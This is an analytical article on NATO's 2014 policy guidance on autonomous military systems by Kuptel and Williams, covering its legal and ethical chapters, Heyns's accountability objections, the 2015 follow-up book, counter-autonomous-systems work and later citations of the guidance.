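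| Public awareness | 2 pages | None | Encourage public debate and inform people about the technology |

Kuptel and Williams cover the subject of the Czech-led technology study on one page near the end of the booklet, not in a chapter. They list the fields that autonomy depends on and add that autonomy also affects how forces test, certify and train with their systems. They were writing for senior people in defence ministries, industry and universities, who may have had little use for engineering detail, but an official could finish the booklet without a clear idea of what machines could do in 2014.

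The operations chapter is more informative, especially on trade-offs. Software tuned for well-tested situations may perform badly in unexpected ones. Vehicles that make more of their own decisions can react faster, but headquarters has less control over them. Policymakers should therefore ask which decision would pass to the machine, where the machine would operate, what would happen if it decided wrongly, and what the military would gain.

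The human factors chapter comes closest to addressing the interoperability that the project's problem statement called for. Nations have different rules on autonomy, so coalition partners need to know which functions of each other's machines are autonomous and which decisions the machines may take. The chapter also covers how bystanders may react to the machines. A bomb-disposal robot that looks like a toy may attract children, and people are likely to fear something called "Predator" but welcome something called "Mercy".

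In the chapter on public awareness, Kuptel and Williams complain that the media confuse a system's purpose with the autonomy of some of its functions. They want transparent debate, but also campaigns to "correctly inform the public". These aims could conflict if the public understood the technology and still objected to it.

The chapters are sometimes inconsistent, probably because the drafters combined texts from different study groups. The definitions chapter warns against the term "autonomous system", yet the legal and ethics chapters use it constantly. The operations chapter leaves out cost savings, but the ethics chapter lists lower cost as a possible benefit. The conclusion adds that many uncrewed systems had needed more staff than expected to process their data and maintain them.

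### Status and limits

The guidance is advisory and does not bind any member of the campaign. The requirement that states review the legality of new systems is based on existing law, but elsewhere "must" expresses only advice, as in the recommendation that policymakers "must encourage transparent, public debate".

Kuptel and Williams concentrate on issues that policymakers should address within five years, or by about the end of 2019. They acknowledge that many of these issues concern developments that are decades away.

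They leave out space and cyber operations. The omission of cyber operations is more awkward, because they class cyber attack and defence systems as a kind of autonomous system. The project's experts thought these systems raised distinct problems and recommended more research on them.

The booklet has no citations, so readers cannot tell which statements come from published research and which from the judgement of workshop participants.

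### What the lawyers could agree on

The legal chapter starts with the weapons themselves. According to Kuptel and Williams, no existing rule of international law specifically prohibits autonomous functions in weapons. A weapon's legality therefore depends on whether forces can use it lawfully, and each state has to review new weapons to make sure they can. In war, lawful use means distinguishing civilians from fighters, taking precautions to spare civilians, and not causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

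Commanders must fully understand how a system will respond on the battlefield. The test is then whether they were reasonably justified in using it in that particular environment. States must take every feasible precaution to prevent mistakes and civilian harm, though the law does not demand perfection.

The requirements are harder to meet outside war. In armed conflict, soldiers may attack people because of their status, such as membership of enemy forces, but in policing, human rights law permits deadly force only because of what a person is doing. A machine would have to recognise an immediate danger to life, estimate the harm its own force would cause, and determine when milder means had run out. Kuptel and Williams conclude that using weapons without these abilities would probably violate human rights, so human operators would have to be involved.

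A state remains responsible for harm caused by its autonomous systems, and negligent ignorance of a fault is generally no excuse, as Arnold later argued in more detail. Operators and commanders remain criminally responsible for war crimes they commit or order through a machine, and for those they fail to prevent, report or prosecute.

Kuptel and Williams infer that states do not need a special treaty to settle state responsibility. This leaves open whether states might want a treaty for another reason, such as to ban certain weapons or to require a minimum level of human control.

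All these conclusions apply states' existing duties, so governments could accept them whatever they thought of a ban. The recommendations are similarly modest. Under them, states would affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous systems, work towards a common understanding of lawful use, and consider equipping the systems to keep records that investigators can audit.

### Heyns's objection

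Eighteen months earlier, Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had been much less confident about accountability. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) warned that it might be impossible to devise an adequate system of legal accountability for robots that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

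A robot has no moral agency, so the responsibility has to fall on people, and Heyns saw difficulties with each group:

- **Commanders** are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. They may not understand a robot's programming well enough to meet that condition.
- **Programmers and manufacturers** might have to pay damages, but many people help to build such a machine, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims would also have to sue from another country, often without the money to do so.

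If nobody could properly be held responsible, every use of the weapon would go unpunished. Heyns thought such a weapon should be considered unlawful.

Kuptel and Williams respond to the same concern, though they do not mention Heyns. They expect that people will still program these weapons, send them on missions and approve their use, much as with existing weapons. They therefore judge the ordinary rules of individual and command responsibility "likely sufficient".

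This is persuasive when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot tell civilians from fighters, but less so when a machine does something nobody foresaw. Kuptel and Williams make criminal responsibility subject to proof of intent, which a commander would probably lack in that case. They also rely on commanders fully understanding the system, which Heyns doubted they could do. Under the project's own definition, autonomous functions may involve learning and adapting to unexpected situations, which adds to the difficulty.

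State responsibility fills part of the gap, and Heyns himself suggested giving it more weight. But it does not punish individuals, and Kuptel and Williams accept that injured people may have no effective way to get a remedy in court.

The ethics chapter is closer to Heyns's views than the legal chapter is. In the ethics chapter, Kuptel and Williams write that determining who is responsible for a malfunction will be harder than with traditional systems, and they want policy to divide responsibility clearly among designers, commanders and operators. Heyns had likewise suggested assigning responsibility before anyone used the weapon. He also proposed recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage whenever a robot killed someone, which goes further than the guidance's advice to consider keeping data.

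The main disagreement is over what states should do until there is an international framework. Heyns called for national moratoria on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until then. The guidance would let each state go ahead if its own legal review found that it could use the weapon lawfully. Heyns pointed out that such reviews are internal, depend on good faith, and need not be made public.

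### The ethical reservations

At the end of the legal chapter, Kuptel and Williams report that some people consider letting machines decide on their own to kill humans incompatible with "the dictates of public conscience."

That phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which Heyns describes as a long-standing and binding rule of the law of armed conflict, and which he writes prohibits weapons that offend public conscience. On that reading, the objection is partly legal. The guidance presents it as ethical and does not consider how that reading would affect the conclusion that existing law permits these weapons.

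In the ethics chapter, Kuptel and Williams suggest that the objection is weaker if an operator or commander has really made the decision. They insist that humans must keep control of decisions that will foreseeably kill civilians until machines can judge such cases reliably, which they considered far beyond the technology of 2014. Because a machine cannot refuse an illegal order, they advise developers to build in constraints and commanders to require higher approval for certain tasks.

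They set possible benefits against these concerns. Machines might choose targets more accurately than soldiers and without anger or fear, and states might be more willing to stop a genocide if they could send mostly machines. But this willingness is also listed as a danger, because states that risk fewer of their own soldiers may use force more readily in general.

The guidance recommends that states develop shared norms for autonomous systems. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November 2026 governments at the UN had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

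### The 2015 book

ACT returned to the subject in the book edited by Williams and Scharre, the second in a series ACT had started on innovation in developing military capabilities. General Paloméros writes in the foreword that the book "had its genesis" in the project. Like the guidance, the book carries a disclaimer, which states that the opinions are those of the contributors and do not necessarily represent NATO's views.

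The book differs from the guidance mainly in having named authors, references and peer review. Its 13 chapters preserve some of the project's work, notably on definitions and state responsibility, in a form that other researchers can check and criticise.

It also covers topics that the guidance omits or mentions only briefly. It gives technology much more space, with chapters on optical sensors for navigation and on simulation. Tom Keeley, an engineer who ran a software company, proposes a way to trace how a system reached a decision, which would help people follow the guidance's advice on auditing. James Anderson and John Matsumura of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, discuss the law and policy of driverless cars, although the project's legal study had excluded civilian uses.

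Williams and Scharre also include a chapter in which Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue that a high level of autonomy is not necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that the best solution combines human and machine control. Their argument supports the guidance's emphasis on trade-offs.

### Countering autonomous systems

Kuptel and Williams had asked for more detailed studies in the campaign's next cycle and listed defence against autonomous systems among the priorities for research. ACT then led a project called "Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems", which Robinson includes among the campaign's past successes. In *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (2016), an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, Haider and Catarrasi describe this project as a follow-on to the 2013–14 one.

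According to Robinson, the new project developed a concept for protecting people, leaders and facilities from autonomous systems, together with policy recommendations. It covered land, air and sea, as well as command, communication and surveillance systems, which brought it closer to the cyber questions that the guidance had set aside. In January 2016, participants met in Norfolk for a war game, where they used cards describing possible future systems to explore how these might change operations and which countermeasures would matter.

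The new team built on the earlier project by defining autonomy by how a machine interacts with humans, regardless of how advanced its technology was. But the team also graded autonomy on a scale from 0 (fully controlled) to 6 (totally independent). Williams had reviewed several such scales for the first project and recommended describing a system's functions instead.

Haider and Catarrasi, who cite the guidance as a source, also propose levels of autonomy as a common baseline for NATO. They note that NATO's official glossary still did not define autonomy or an autonomous weapon. So two years after the guidance was published, NATO had not adopted the project's definition in its standard terminology, although the guidance had urged policymakers to involve standards bodies.

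They also disagree with the guidance on law. In their view, international law did not yet address the legal and ethical issues that highly automated weapons might raise.

### Later citations and a doubtful quotation

Researchers at the Danish Centre for Military Studies consulted the guidance. Their report, *In, On, or Out of the Loop?*, which the Danish press covered in February 2017, lists it in the bibliography along with three chapters of the book. The report recommends that Denmark develop a general policy on weapons with autonomous functions, which Denmark and most other advanced democracies still lacked. The bibliography does not show that the guidance led the researchers to this recommendation.

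An academic survey of definitions, from 2022 or later, quotes the guidance's statement that machines are autonomous only with respect to certain functions. In the guidance, this statement was part of an argument against trying to define "autonomous systems" at all.

Kuptel (2019) returned to the subject in *Autonomisation of security and defence systems*, an article published by the War Studies University in Poland. The article describes international efforts to build awareness of autonomous systems, encourage interoperability, and support the development and use of these systems and defence against them. These aims are almost identical to the project's problem statement, but Kuptel attributes this account of them to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded to promote a ban. The attribution may be a mistake.

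A different problem arises in NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), a project sheet from the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control. It contains a quotation about artificial intelligence and attributes it to the campaign, without giving a title or page. The quotation closely resembles the introduction to the guidance, but with several changes:

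| Subject | Guidance, 2014 | Quotation, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is becoming more common | "systems with autonomous capabilities" | "systems employing… [Artificial Intelligence (AI)]…" |
| The effects on military operations | "wide ranging implications" | "broad and significant" |
| What policymakers should consider | "the role of autonomy" | "The role of AI in military systems" |

The square brackets mark the first substitution, but the other two changes are unmarked. The quotation's last sentence, on human control, matches the guidance word for word, but in the guidance it comes before the rest of the passage.

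The writer at NATO C2COE probably adapted the guidance, but may have quoted another campaign document with similar wording. The published guidance does not support the quotation as worded. Kuptel and Williams treat artificial intelligence as a concept that helps to explain autonomy, not as another name for it, and their statement about what policymakers should consider concerns autonomy.

The project is less visible in NATO's later policy. NATO's published text on its plan for autonomous systems does not mention the campaign or the guidance. It refers to the alliance's six principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence, and to guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the parties to the UN weapons convention endorsed in 2019.

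Some of the plan's aims resemble the project's. NATO wants its members to develop a shared understanding of autonomous systems, make their systems work together, protect themselves against hostile ones, and earn public trust. But any alliance planning to use such systems would probably want the same things, so the resemblance is not evidence that the plan drew on the guidance.
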